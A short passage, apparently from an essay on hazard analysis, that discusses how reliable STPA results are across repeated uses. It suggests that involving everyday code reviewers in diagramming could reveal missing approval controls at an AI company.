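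Even one analyst may not get the same results twice. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured how consistent each person's STPA results were from one use to the next, and how accurately the person predicted risks. Consistency and accuracy were both weak to moderate, with no significant difference between STPA and two other systems-based methods. The study didn't measure agreement between analysts or include HAZOP. Teams doing a procedural HAZOP would start from the same written steps, but they could still find different problems in them.

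Involving more people in drawing the diagram may help. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* considered full STPA too complex for its participants, so it asked them to concentrate on mapping the system and used the result in its own analysis. At an AI company, someone who reviews code every day would probably notice quickly that the diagram had no command for approving code.
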